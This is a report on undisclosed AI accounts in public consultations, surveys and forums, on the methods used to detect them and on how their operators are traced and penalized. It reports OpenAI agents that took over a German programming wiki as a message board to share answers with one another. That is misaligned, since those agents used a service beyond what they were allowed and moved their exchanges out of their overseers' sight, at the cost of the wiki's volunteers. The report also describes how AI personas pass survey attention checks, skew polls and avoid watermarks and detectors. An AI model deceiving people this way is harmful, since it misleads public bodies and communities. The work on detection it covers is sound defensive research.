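The Guardian called them AI bots, but Maani and Gilmore don't say that AI was involved, and the responses didn't require it, since a short script can tick three boxes. The department identified the bot responses, but the researchers could not check its classification because it refused to release the technical data. They suspect a coordinated campaign of the kind the tobacco industry has run before, but found no evidence of who sent the responses.

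An agent could have avoided all of those mistakes by answering the whole form and writing a different paragraph each time, perhaps posing as a worried shop owner. Its operator would still have to hide the shared connections, but commercial services will do this for a fee. The researchers recommend better screening and questions about conflicts of interest, but concede that tests such as CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out bots, only raise the cost of a campaign. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos pointed out that each barrier also makes it harder for real people to respond.

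The British case falls outside all three kinds of rule. A consultation isn't an election, ticking boxes doesn't generate text that Article 50 would require anyone to mark or label, and the form belonged to the government, not a platform. The government's own screening was the only obstacle.

### Comment counts

A campaign may not need bots to make an opinion look popular. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov, the US government's site for comments on proposed rules, could state how many people it represented. The site added that number, up to 999,999, to the public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a land-management proposal, whose count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists had meanwhile reported 500,000 comments on new rules for federal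 grants, when the real number was just over 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question on September 4, about two months after Marcum and Haddad published their test.

Fake comments also predate language models. In 2017, the US telecommunications regulator received millions of them about net neutrality. Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026) describes a Bloomberg examination of nearly 12,000 comments supporting a federal rule on retirement savings, some of which carried the names of dead people. AI may have written them, but someone could have produced them with just a list of names and a template.

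There is a case for not worrying much about the number of comments. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to read and answer such comments as federal officials, note in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that US law requires agencies to consider the arguments in comments but not how many they receive. On that view, a good argument from a machine is as useful as one from a person, and ten thousand copies of it add nothing. But elected boards and newspapers do look at totals, and someone still has to read the letters to find the useful ones.

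That work is growing even where nobody intends to deceive. A senior caseworker for Britain's Labour Party estimated that half of the emails the party receives are at least partly written by AI, up from very few in 2024, according to a Guardian report summarized by the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). Researchers in Berlin and at two AI governance organizations call swamping public bodies with AI requests "agentic flooding". Most of the emails presumably come from real constituents with real complaints, like the resident with the zoning plan. Neither disclosure law requires private people to label them, and an "AI" label wouldn't help a caseworker decide which to answer first.

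### AI respondents in surveys

Officials also learn what the public thinks from opinion surveys, and most online surveys assume that sensible answers come from humans. Westwood (2025) tested this assumption with an AI agent in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. Survey researchers screen out careless respondents and simple bots with attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. The agent passed 99.8% of these checks in 6,000 trials, according to the published abstract in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). It answered as one invented person throughout a survey, remembered its earlier answers and matched its writing to that person's level of education. It could also follow instructions to skew a poll's results.

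Skewing a close poll takes very few fake respondents. Suppose 505 of 1,000 people favor one candidate and 495 the other. Eleven agents that pick the second candidate would put that candidate ahead. Pollsters give extra weight to groups that answer too rarely, such as young men, so an operator who chose the right personas would need fewer.

Westwood showed what an agent can do but did not measure how often people use one. Most operators are unlikely to target polls, but many online surveys pay respondents, so an operator could make money with an agent that completes hundreds of them. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) dispute the size of the problem in practice, arguing that the article and two follow-ups overstate the case and confuse separate risks. The journal that had published Westwood rejected their reply, and they posted it themselves in May 2026. One of them works for Prolific,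 which recruits participants for online studies, and another used to advise it. They have a reason to play the problem down, but they also know the business. The 99.8% figure is not an estimate of how many respondents are fake.

The survey firm Verasight responded within days of the article's publication with *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025). It accepted that AI agents answer questions differently from people and could bias results undetected, but argued that solutions exist. If answers no longer reveal an agent, a firm has to know more about whom it recruited, for example by mailing invitations to home addresses. That is slower and more expensive than letting anyone sign up.

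Disclosure laws rarely apply to AI survey respondents. Because a survey answer is not a sale, California's law would apply only if prosecutors could show that the operator had faked a poll to influence the vote. Article 50 does not require a mark on a ticked box, which counts as an action, or on very short written answers. A survey firm can forbid agents in its terms, and if it detects them, it can refuse to pay for their answers.

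### Small communities

Volunteers who run small forums and wikis lack the technical data that large platforms have, and often only one person is moderating. In November, computer etiquette's *community forum moderation* (2026) answered a letter from a forum moderator who described such a case. A new member had posted about their own project in text that looked AI-written. The moderator removed a post and explained that the forum preferred human conversation. Soon afterwards, a group of new accounts turned up to defend the member.

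The moderator thought the accounts were bots. They may have been, but friends of the member would have looked much the same. The blog advised publishing a short policy on AI posts, deleting the accounts without waiting for proof, and letting anyone removed by mistake get in touch. That is reasonable for a hobby forum, where a mistaken ban annoys someone for an evening, but it would be a much worse policy for a town's main discussion group before a vote.

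This is also one of the few cases that California's law might cover. If the project was for sale and the accounts were bots posing as happy customers, the operator would be deceiving people about the content of the posts to make a sale. Article 50 would require any AI among them that conversed with members to disclose that it was AI. A prosecutor seems unlikely to take an interest, and the moderator had dealt with the matter by deleting a few accounts.

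Agents can also disturb a community without an operator telling them to. In September 2026, outside researchers disclosed that OpenAI agents had taken over DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki, and used it as a message board to share answers with one another (TechSpot, *OpenAI agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board*, 2026). OpenAI said it was investigating (Bonifacic, *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*, 2026). California's law requires an intent to mislead, which seems to be missing here. The European Commission expects agents to disclose themselves wherever they are likely to meet people, but these agents were writing mainly for each other. The wiki's volunteers needed the agents to stop posting, which a label would not have achieved.

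### What the known cases can show

In these cases, only the forum moderator caught the operator by recognizing machine-written prose. The Zurich team confessed, and Westwood was testing his own agent. The bots in the vaping consultation repeated themselves, and the California campaign sent 20,000 emails to an agency that has to open its records. A few dozen varied letters spread over several months would have had none of these weaknesses, and neither would the campaign's invented nurse if she kept to one local group. Maani told the Guardian that we don't know about the cases we can't catch.

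The known cases therefore prove that some uses of undisclosed AI are possible, and they set a minimum for how often these occur. But like the totals in takedown reports, they can't show how common undisclosed AI is or whether it is spreading. Even the minimum may be too high, because reporters tend to write "AI" where the evidence shows only automation. For example, most people would list the vaping bots as AI interference, though perhaps they shouldn't.

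The Zurich experiment is the exception, because the operators revealed all their accounts, including those that nobody had caught. Reddit had removed 21 of the 34 (62%). That rate is a poor basis for estimating what share of such accounts Reddit catches in general. All 34 had the same operators and method, so they are closer to one test than 34. The researchers were not professionals at hiding, and a more careful operator might have lost far fewer accounts. Reddit has also changed its rules since.

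Public bodies could produce figures like this without deceiving the public. An agency could hire a contractor to add a few hundred invented responses to its next consultation and withhold the list of them until staff had finished screening. The agency would then know what share the screening had missed, and could delete all the invented responses before counting.

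## Detecting AI accounts

In those cases, hardly anyone but the forum moderator relied on the writing itself. Investigators can also score a text with detection software, check it for hidden watermarks, or examine an account's habits and its links to other accounts. Any of these tests can miss an AI account or flag a person by mistake. Adjusting a test to accuse fewer people lets more AI accounts through, so its catch rate means little without its false-alarm rate.

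### Human judgment

In conversation tests, judges usually failed to pick out the machine even though they knew to look for one. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested people without that warning. In the study, 786 online recruits worked on a shared task in three-person text chats, often with undisclosed AI teammates, then judged who had been human. They called AI teammates AI 31.7% of the time and human teammates AI 27.6% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Recruits who knew more about AI did no better.

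The AI teammates did write differently from the human ones, using fewer function words (such as "the" and "of"), a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone. A statistical model trained on such features identified the AI in 95.3% of the groups that had one, compared with the third expected from guessing. But the model was trained and tested on the same kind of agent, and other agents might write differently. Recruits tended to suspect teammates who replied quickly, although the AI teammates were, if anything, slower.

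A single post gives readers less evidence to judge by. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), people correctly identified 67.3% of the human-written posts but only 43.0% of the posts an AI had reworked. Telling the AI not to sound like AI did not make its posts harder to identify.

Suspicious readers catch more AI but also wrongly accuse more people. Members of r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community, judge whether images, videos and other media are AI-made. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) checked 285 of their verdicts and found that 72.3% were right. The community caught 95 of the 119 AI items but flagged 55 real ones, so more than a third of its accusations were false. The study covered media rather than accounts, but a platform that relied on reports from alert users could expect a similar problem.

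### Text classifiers on short posts

A text classifier gives a passage a score, and whoever runs it chooses the score above which a text counts as AI-written. Some classifiers need no training and measure how predictable the text is to a language model, since models tend to choose likelier words than people do. Others learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing.

Most of these tools work best on long passages, but social media posts are short. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested three untrained detectors on passages of 10 to 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They set each detector to flag 5% of human passages at every length. The best, Binoculars, caught 59% of AI passages at 200 tokens, 21.6% at 50 and 10.5% at 10. Fifty tokens is about the length of a short comment, so nearly four in five AI comments of that length would go undetected.

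The reason is statistical. The detector averages a weak clue over all the tokens, and in a short text, chance can easily outweigh the clue. Janga and Zhan derive how long a text has to be for a detector to reach a given catch rate:

required length ∝ (spread ÷ gap)²

The gap is the difference between the average scores of AI and human tokens, and the spread is how much the scores vary from token to token. If a newer model halves the gap, the detector needs four times as much text.

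A detector setting chosen for long texts can wrongly flag many short texts written by humans. The Binoculars setting that Janga and Zhan chose at 200 tokens flagged 29% of human passages at 10 tokens. The rate of false flags also varies with the kind of text. At 50 tokens, one detector with a single setting for all sources flagged 13.2% of human-written passages from Wikipedia but only 0.8% of those from news.

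*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) also reports trouble with short texts, though not for the same detectors. Cutting documents to 50 words lowered the catch rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 72% to 32%. RADAR seemed to improve, but only because it was flagging 61% of human texts at a setting meant to flag 1%. Binoculars was stable at every length tested, which contradicts Janga and Zhan. The two teams may have used different texts and AI models, and a platform could not know in advance which result would apply to its users.

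Detectors work much better when trained on realistic imitations. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, replying in the same threads at about the same length. They trained classifiers on the pairs of real and imitated messages and measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random AI message higher than a random human one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On users the classifiers had not seen, the best reached 0.97, while existing tools scored between 0.60 and 0.70.

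The researchers also tested their classifiers on fox8, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that posted text written by ChatGPT. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer identified the network through posts that revealed an AI had written them. *AgentRob* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fox8 accounts evaded the classifiers that existed then. The best of the new classifiers scored only 0.72 on single fox8 posts.

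When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of all of an account's posts, however, AUC on fox8 rose to 0.99, and 20 posts per account were enough for about 0.97. This fits Janga and Zhan's arithmetic, since 20 short posts add up to one long text. It is also the most encouraging result in this research for detecting agents that chat for months, because they leave a long record.

Trokhymovych and colleagues are cautious about that result because the fox8 accounts were easy to spot, having revealed themselves, and were created before AI writing reached its current quality. In the researchers' own data, the larger of the two models was harder to detect, and both were harder to detect when given the user's replies in similar threads. *CrisisFake* (2026) cites earlier work in which training a model on people's social media posts made its text much harder to detect.

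False alarms affect some groups more than others. Janga and Zhan note that several detectors flag non-native English writers as machines, and they advise against basing any decision about a person on a short-text detector alone. Trokhymovych and colleagues oppose automatic bans and want a human to review every punishment. But a reviewer who only rereads the posts adds little, because people are bad at recognizing AI text.

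### Watermarks

A watermark lets software identify AI text by a mark the AI's maker added, instead of guessing from style. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" words and others before the model writes each word, and the model slightly favors the green ones in a way readers don't notice. Anyone with the key can count the green words and calculate how likely a human-written text is to contain that many.

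Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all words are green and the model picks a green one 70% of the time. A 20-word post by the model would have about 14 green words, but a person would use at least 14 by chance about 6% of the time, which is too often to justify an accusation. A 200-word text would have about 140, and a person would reach that less than once in a million texts. As with classifiers, software could combine an account's short posts to get a long enough text.

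Watermarks therefore have an advantage over classifiers, because their false-alarm rate can be calculated and doesn't depend on how people write. Janga and Zhan confirm that the catch rate still depends on text length, but they didn't test watermarks because their AI texts had none.

Watermarks also have practical limits. Where only one word fits naturally, as in a name or a stock phrase, the watermark can't steer the model toward a word on its green list. Rewriting the text weakens the watermark. An operator who runs an open-weight model can leave the watermark out, so the foreign network's posts would never carry one.

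A platform would also need a way to check for each AI company's watermark. If it checked every post for twenty watermarks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, it would flag about 18% of human posts. To avoid that, it would have to make each check much stricter, and would then miss more short texts. A watermark also only shows that an AI produced the words, so the complaint that a person had a chatbot tidy up would carry the same mark as the invented nurse's posts.

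### Account behavior

The first bot detectors looked mostly at how an account behaved, not at what its posts meant. *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* (Ferrara, 2023) lists the early warning signs: very frequent posting, a recently created account, many follows but few followers, and repetitive content. Bot operators learned to avoid each of these signs, and some real people show all of them. Researchers then trained software on large collections of known bot and human accounts to weigh many weak signs together.

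According to Liu and colleagues, a 2024 study by Feng and colleagues found that bots using language models also cut these detectors' performance by 30%. The study found that language models trained for detection could outperform the older methods.

A recent detector, described by Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *TRACE-Bot*, reports some of the highest scores. It uses three kinds of information about an account:

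- **Profile:** the name, self-description, location, creation date, follower numbers and settings.
- **Activity:** the order in which the account posts, reposts and replies. Software compresses this sequence, and a very regular one shrinks more than a varied one.
- **Posts:** the scores that two existing AI-text detectors give to the account's tweets.

TRACE-Bot classifies each account as a human or an AI-driven bot. Wang and colleagues used two datasets. Fox8-23 contains the 1,140 fox8 accounts and 1,140 human accounts, and BotSim-24 contains 1,906 bots from a simulated social network and 1,000 humans. TRACE-Bot correctly classified 98.46% of the test accounts in Fox8-23 and 97.50% in BotSim-24.

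Those scores are weak evidence of how well the detector would work on accounts from other sources. Wang and colleagues randomly split each collection, training on 60% of the accounts and testing on 20%, so the test bots came from the same source as the training bots. They never trained on one collection and tested on the other. They also warn that the detector, built on English-language Twitter accounts, may adapt poorly to other platforms and languages.

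A detector could score well on Fox8-23 by learning how old and new Twitter profiles differ, because the dataset's bots are from 2023 while its humans come from older collections, some of them from 2017 and 2018. When Wang and colleagues gave TRACE-Bot only the profiles, it did as well on Fox8-23 as with all three kinds of information, and it did better on BotSim-24, with 99.0% correct. The writing and activity, which should matter most for detecting a humanlike agent, therefore added nothing in those tests. This is what one would expect if the detector had learned the wrong thing, but it doesn't prove that it did.

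*Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (Qiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which detectors trained on 13 older collections had to classify accounts from two they had not seen, fox8 and a 2020 collection of Twitter accounts. Guessing earns around 50% on the paper's score, which averages performance on bots and on humans. A random forest, a standard machine-learning method, scored 23% on fox8. The ChatGPT accounts probably resembled the humans in the older data more than they resembled the bots.

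Their own method has a language model summarize each account's posts, then trains the detector to ignore features that only identify which collection an account came from. It reached 94% on fox8 but only about 77% on the 2020 accounts. The fox8 result is real progress because it shows that a detector can recognize AI-driven accounts without having trained on any, but the lower score on the 2020 accounts shows that a good score on one unseen group doesn't guarantee a good score on the next. Asking a chatbot without special training doesn't work either, since GPT-5.4-nano judged only about 40% of the fox8 accounts correctly.

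None of these studies tested the kind of agent that worries legislators, one that uses a current model and keeps up a persona for months on a real platform. To run that test, researchers would need a large set of accounts known to be AI-run, and the fox8 accounts were identified only because their posts accidentally revealed it.

### Why a good test still accuses mostly people

Even if a detector kept its laboratory accuracy in the real world, most of the accounts it flagged could be human. Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts and 1% of them are AI-run. That 1% is the base rate. A test catches 95% of AI accounts and wrongly flags 2% of people, which makes it slightly worse than TRACE-Bot on Fox8-23. (Wang and colleagues' figures imply about 4 false alarms among 228 people, or 1.8%, though four mistakes are too few to pin the rate down.)

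The test flags 950 of the 1,000 AI accounts and 1,980 of the 99,000 human accounts. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are AI-run, is 950 out of 2,930, or 32%. A platform that banned every flagged account would remove about two human accounts for every AI account.

Precision depends heavily on the share of accounts that are AI-run, which nobody knows. If that share were 10%, 84% of the accounts flagged by the same test would be AI-run, but if it were 0.1%, fewer than 5% would be. Campaigns can be rare on a whole platform and common in one thread, so a test that is too imprecise to use across the platform may still be useful in a suspicious discussion.

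Suppose a platform also checks a second, independent signal, such as a payment card or device shared with other suspicious accounts. This signal appears in 60% of AI accounts and 3% of human accounts.

| | AI-run | Human | Share that is AI-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| Flagged by the test | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| Flagged, with the second signal | 570 | 59 | 91% |
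| Flagged, without the second signal | 380 | 1,921 | 17% |

When the platform flags only accounts that show both signals, about 91% of those it flags are AI, and it wrongly accuses 59 people instead of 1,980. The odds that an account is AI start at 1 to 99. Failing the test multiplies them by 47.5, because 95% of AI accounts fail it and 2% of people do. The second signal appears in 60% of AI accounts and 3% of human ones, so it multiplies the odds by another 20, to nearly 10 to 1.

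Requiring both signals reduces the share of AI accounts the platform catches from 95% to 57%. The gain in precision also depends on the two signals being independent. Members of a language school, for example, might write in a similar, careful style and also share an internet connection. If 20% of the people wrongly flagged by the first signal also showed the second, instead of 3%, precision would be only 59%.

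The last row of the table applies to a lone agent. If the campaign's nurse is its only account, she shares no device or payment card with any other suspicious account, which makes her look more human. A platform that acted on flagged accounts like hers would be wrong five times out of six.

### Links between accounts

A link is any trace two accounts share, such as the same device, internet connection or payment card, posts made at the same moments, or repeated wording. Platforms can see all of these, but outside researchers see only the public ones. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) notes that researchers who study accounts one at a time can miss coordination that shows up when they compare accounts.

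Comparing accounts works better on larger networks because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of accounts. Two hundred accounts form 19,900 pairs, and ten times as many accounts would form about a hundred times as many pairs. If, hypothetically, a careful operator let only one pair in a thousand share a visible trace, a network of 200 accounts would still leave about 20 traces. Investigators need only one good lead, because they can follow a known account's links to the next one. A single account forms no pairs, so this method can't detect it.

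*Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) looked for links between accounts in public data by measuring how often each pair reposted the same users, used the same hashtags, linked to the same web pages, chose the same words and shared the same images. It kept only the strongest 0.001% of these similarities and combined them into a map of tightly linked groups. Such a map shows which accounts act together, but not whether AI is involved or anyone is lying.

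The accuracy of these methods is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the members of a real campaign. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) got around this by adding AI-written campaigns to 1.07 million real messages from 195 public Telegram channels. Methods that look for identical text, shared web links or matching times failed once a campaign reworded its messages, spread them out or left out the links. Comparing the meaning of messages, in any language, recovered loud campaigns but not quiet ones. This method also produced more false alarms for some political perspectives than for others, which would be awkward for a platform accused of bias.

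Antonakaki and Ioannidis also tested the methods on a simulated Telegram where AI wrote the ordinary messages too, and every method failed. The simulated messages were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones, so a campaign no longer stood out. The researchers treat this as a flaw in the simulation. A real platform where most people wrote with the same few models could have a milder form of the same problem.

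Operators who run several AI accounts don't necessarily leave obvious links between them, even when they have little reason to hide. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) examined 27,270 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for signs of a shared operator: identical posts, matching posting times, numbered variants of one name and agents replying to themselves. Only 13.7% showed any of these signs, and 20 agents showed three or more. Nobody knows how many of the others shared an operator, so the study can't show how often these signs detect one.

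*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that not all coordination comes from manipulation, and cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the patterns of an influence campaign without a human directing them. In cases like the forty residents and their agents, shared devices or payment methods would be better evidence of a single operator than similar arguments, because separate households would have their own devices and payment methods.

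### Can defenders keep up?

Defenders reasonably argue that better writing solves only one of an operator's problems. Every account still needs a registration and an internet connection, and many operators pay for advertising. Meta found about 575,000 accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably for use later, when their age would make them look more trustworthy. Most were dormant, and they had written too little for a text classifier to flag, but the way they were produced left a pattern.

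Other operators in Meta's August report depended on suppliers. One network targeting France and several African countries seems to have got some of its fake profiles from account farms, and it spent about $21,400 on advertising. Another used language models to write unique articles for its fake news sites, but then carelessly posted identical messages from different accounts in quick succession. Meta argues that specialization among criminals helps investigators, since "each handoff is a seam we can target".

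The argument for behavioral detection is strongest for large operations. Meta says the method still works but gives no accuracy figures, and its evidence is the networks it caught. Some of those were careful. An Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan kept separate staff and devices for each of its invented news brands and held accounts in reserve, but it still had 118 accounts and pages for Meta to connect.

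AI agents weaken the argument because they make it easy to vary how accounts behave, and the Telegram experiment suggests that modest variation is enough to defeat the public detection methods. Varied behavior doesn't remove every link between accounts, so the operator still has to pay for separate connections and devices. But smaller operations need fewer resources. A single persona in one town's group needs only one account and no advertising, and the platform has no related accounts to compare it with.

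Platforms can still use a lone agent's posting history to try to detect it. If twenty posts were enough to classify fox8's accounts, detecting a more humanlike model that halved the gap between AI and human writing might take about eighty, by the same arithmetic as before. A talkative persona would write that many in a few weeks, so it is too early to say that a single agent can't be caught, particularly if platforms train classifiers on text from the newest models.

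But an account's text can only show that a machine wrote it, not that a machine runs the account. A real nurse who dictates her thoughts and has a chatbot write them up could get the same classifier score as an AI agent posing as a nurse. Trokhymovych and colleagues cite research showing that AI-written text on social media has risen substantially since 2022. As more people write this way, text classifiers will flag more of them, and platforms will increasingly need evidence from outside the text.

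## Tracing operators and verifying people

Even a classifier that never made a mistake couldn't identify who runs the nurse's account. To find the operator's name, investigators need the records that operators leave with the companies they use, such as a payment or a phone number. Enforcers have traced and penalized some operators this way, though no reported penalty was for violating a bot disclosure law. Platforms can also verify people before letting them post, which makes tracing less necessary but requires honest users to give up some privacy.

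### Who holds which records

| Record | Who holds it | What it can show | How operators weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Banks, payment apps, sellers of advertising | Whose money paid | Intermediaries, cryptocurrency |
| Phone numbers and calls | Phone companies | Who rented a number or sent a call | Rented numbers |
| Devices | Platforms | Which accounts share a phone or computer | Separate devices |
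| Internet connections | Platforms, internet providers | A location and a subscriber | VPNs and other proxies |
| AI use | AI companies | Instructions, drafts, customer details | Running an open-weight model |

No company holds all five kinds. In a gift-card scam that Meta broke up in 2026, more than 500,000 accounts and pages appeared to come from many countries, but a small number of devices ran a disproportionate share of them. Meta linked the core of the network to people in Nigeria. Platforms usually trace an operation only as far as a country or a company because, unlike prosecutors and regulators, they can't subpoena records from others.

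Cooperation helps, as when Meta, other companies and the police acted together against scam compounds in Southeast Asia in May 2026. Coinbase froze more than $3 million in cryptocurrency, Microsoft suspended roughly 20,000 accounts, SpaceX cut off thousands of satellite internet kits, and Thai police made 63 arrests. Scammers have to collect money from their victims, a step that Meta notes they still haven't automated. But a campaign that only tries to persuade people doesn't collect money from them, so it leaves fewer payments to trace.

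An AI company's records can be the most revealing, since operators have typed their plans into ChatGPT. A platform could also send the company a suspicious comment, and the company could search for it in any replies it had stored. A match would lead to a customer's account, with billing details and a login history.

None of this exists when the operator runs an open-weight model on their own machine. (An operator who rents a server leaves a billing record with the hosting company, which normally doesn't see what the model writes.) The other four rows of the table still apply, because the account has to register and connect like any other. For the campaign's single nurse, who buys no advertising, those records may amount to one phone number and one internet connection, which lead to the campaign only if someone on its staff was careless.

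### The robocall that imitated President Biden

The best-documented case of tracing an AI deception began on January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. Thousands of voters received phone calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who had nothing to do with the calls and was campaigning for Biden.

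The Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes how investigators found the operator. An industry group that traces illegal calls under federal law found that Lingo Telecom was the first company to put a number of the calls onto the phone network. Lingo said it had received them from Life Corporation. In an answer dated February 7, seventeen days after the calls, Life named an affiliated firm, Voice Broadcasting, and that firm's client, the political consultant Steve Kramer.

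In emails, Kramer ordered the calls, sent a list of voters and chose the false number, which he had found in campaign finance filings. A screenshot from the payment app Venmo showed that his father had paid $150 on his behalf to the New Orleans magician who made the recording. Kramer also admitted everything in an interview with investigators.

The investigators hardly needed to analyze the AI. Every company in the chain was an American business with customer records, and phone companies can identify which company handed them a call. Social networks have no equivalent chain, because a post goes straight from the operator's connection, or a proxy, to the platform.

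The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for 9,581 calls, or about $626 a call, under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which bans sending false caller information with intent to defraud or cause harm. Cooley's *FCC Proposes Big Fines for Robocall Violations* (2024) reports that the proposed fine was not based on the AI voice. If Kramer had displayed his own number, that law would not have applied, however convincing the voice was. The FCC confirmed only on February 8, after the calls, that AI voices fall under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts calls with artificial voices. It did not accuse Kramer or Lingo of breaking that act, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024), though Lingo settled for $1 million.

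State prosecutors were less successful. They charged Kramer with 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him of all 22 in June 2025. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, reports that Kramer called the primary a meaningless straw poll because the national party hadn't sanctioned it. The defense also argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden wasn't a declared candidate. Kramer had admitted organizing the calls, so the question at trial was whether they fit the offenses.

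Three voters and the League of Women Voters also sued him. He never appeared, so the court took their factual allegations as true. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) calculated each voter's damages as $500 under the telephone act and $2,000 under two state election laws, then tripled the total to $7,500 because he had acted knowingly. One of those state laws requires recorded political messages to identify who is sending them and who paid. This requirement is the closest any of these penalties came to a disclosure duty, but it concerns the sponsor, so it would have applied equally to a human impressionist. According to the League of Women Voters, the final judgment also permanently bars Kramer from running deceptive robocall campaigns that frighten voters away from any US election.

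Investigators had named Kramer within weeks, and he had confessed, but almost two years later, in December 2025, he was still refusing to pay either the voters' $22,500 or the FCC's $6 million, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The FCC may also be losing interest in restricting such calls. Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reported in October that the agency was considering a conservative group's request to loosen the rules on political robocalls, including those with AI voices.

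### Fake comments on net neutrality

New York has collected money from people who faked public opinion, though it took years. In 2017 the FCC received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all content equally. The state's attorney general, Letitia James, later found that nearly 18 million were fake. According to Law & Crime, the broadband industry paid for a campaign that submitted about 8.5 million of those, using real people's names without their consent, including the name of someone who had been dead for seven years.

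The industry had hired lead generators, marketing companies that were meant to attract consumers with offers such as gift cards and ask them to join the campaign. Nearly all of these companies made up the responses. To prove it, investigators went through tens of thousands of internal emails, along with bank records and invoices, according to the New York Office of the Attorney General's *Fake Comments*.

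In 2021 three lead generators, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay $3.7 million, $550,000 and $150,000 respectively. Insurance Journal (2023) reported a second round in which three more companies agreed to pay $615,000 in total, some of it to authorities in San Diego and Colorado. Fluent's payment works out at about 77 cents for each of its 4.8 million fake comments. Another company, Lead ID, made up responses for 1.5 million people and paid $30,000, or two cents per person. The actual penalty per fake was lower in both cases, because the two companies had also faked messages for other campaigns.

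The two rounds of penalties total about $5 million, slightly more than the $4.2 million the industry's group had spent on the campaign. That would deter people if they expected to be caught every time, but they can hardly have expected that. The FCC had also repealed the rules years before anyone paid.

The broadband companies paid nothing in these settlements. The attorney general found no evidence that they knew directly of the fraud, and so did not find that they had broken New York law. A campaign could therefore avoid liability under New York law by hiring an agency and asking no questions, as it could under Article 50.

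New York treated the scheme as fraud and impersonation, and that approach depended on the companies having used real people's identities. Lead generators in 2017 needed real names to make their comments look genuine. An AI can now invent a resident and write a letter in her name, in a style of her own, so no real person finds their name on it and complains.

### Sanctions on Doppelganger's contractors

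The US government has also penalized people behind Doppelganger, the Russian operation that imitates news sites. In March 2024 the U.S. Department of the Treasury sanctioned two Moscow companies, Social Design Agency and Structura, and the men who ran them, Ilya Gambashidze and Nikolai Tupikin (*Treasury Sanctions Actors Supporting Kremlin-Directed Malign Influence Efforts*, 2024). The Treasury said they had worked at the direction of Russia's presidential administration.

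Willkie (2024), a law firm, explains that the sanctions rest on an executive order against people who act for the Russian government. The sanctions freeze any property the men and companies have in the United States and generally forbid Americans to do business with them. The Treasury also published cryptocurrency addresses belonging to Gambashidze, so any exchange can refuse to handle money from those addresses. TRM Labs' *US Treasury Sanctions Russian Actors In Connection with Disinformation Campaign* reports that one of them was in use from April 2022 until the month of the sanctions.

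In September 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice seized 32 of Doppelganger's web domains. Its announcement, *Justice Department Disrupts Covert Russian Government-Sponsored Foreign Malign Influence Operation*, cites money-laundering and criminal trademark law. Trademark law fits an operation that copies real newspapers, but it wouldn't fit one that invents its own news brands, as some of Doppelganger's offshoots have done since.

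Sanctions don't require the government to arrest or convict anyone, so they are the only one of these penalties that could reach the invented foreign network. They also require less public proof than a trial. How much they hurt depends on whether the sanctioned person has money or customers in the West, and Doppelganger was still running in October 2026. Meta has seen spyware companies come back under new names after sanctions.

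In nearly all these cases the operator had used something that belonged to someone else, such as a phone number, a citizen's name, a president's voice or a newspaper's brand. Prosecutors could rely on laws that already protected those owners. The campaign's nurse has a face and name that belong to no real person, so only a disclosure duty or a platform's rules would make using her a violation in itself. There are no reported cases yet under either California's or the EU's disclosure duty.

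### Checks before posting

If operators are hard to trace afterward, platforms can make people prove something first. The lightest common check is a code sent by text message, which ties an account to a phone number. But operators can rent phone numbers. At a hypothetical but modest price of 25 cents each, the campaign could equip 300 personas for $75, and a number for the lone nurse would cost 25 cents.

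Such checks have to deal with accounts that software creates in bursts, like the roughly 575,000 that Meta found in Pakistan. Many of these had generated Hindi names that no Hindi speaker would use, the equivalent of "SSSSS KKKKK". Meta noticed the names and some signs left at registration.

Meta thinks one group probably built this inventory for others to use, though it can't rule out a single operator. If so, selling the accounts also prevents attribution, because the registration records lead to whoever made them, who may not know what a later buyer does with them. At 25 cents each, phone checks for all the accounts would have cost about $144,000, which might deter a scammer who expects to lose most of them within days.

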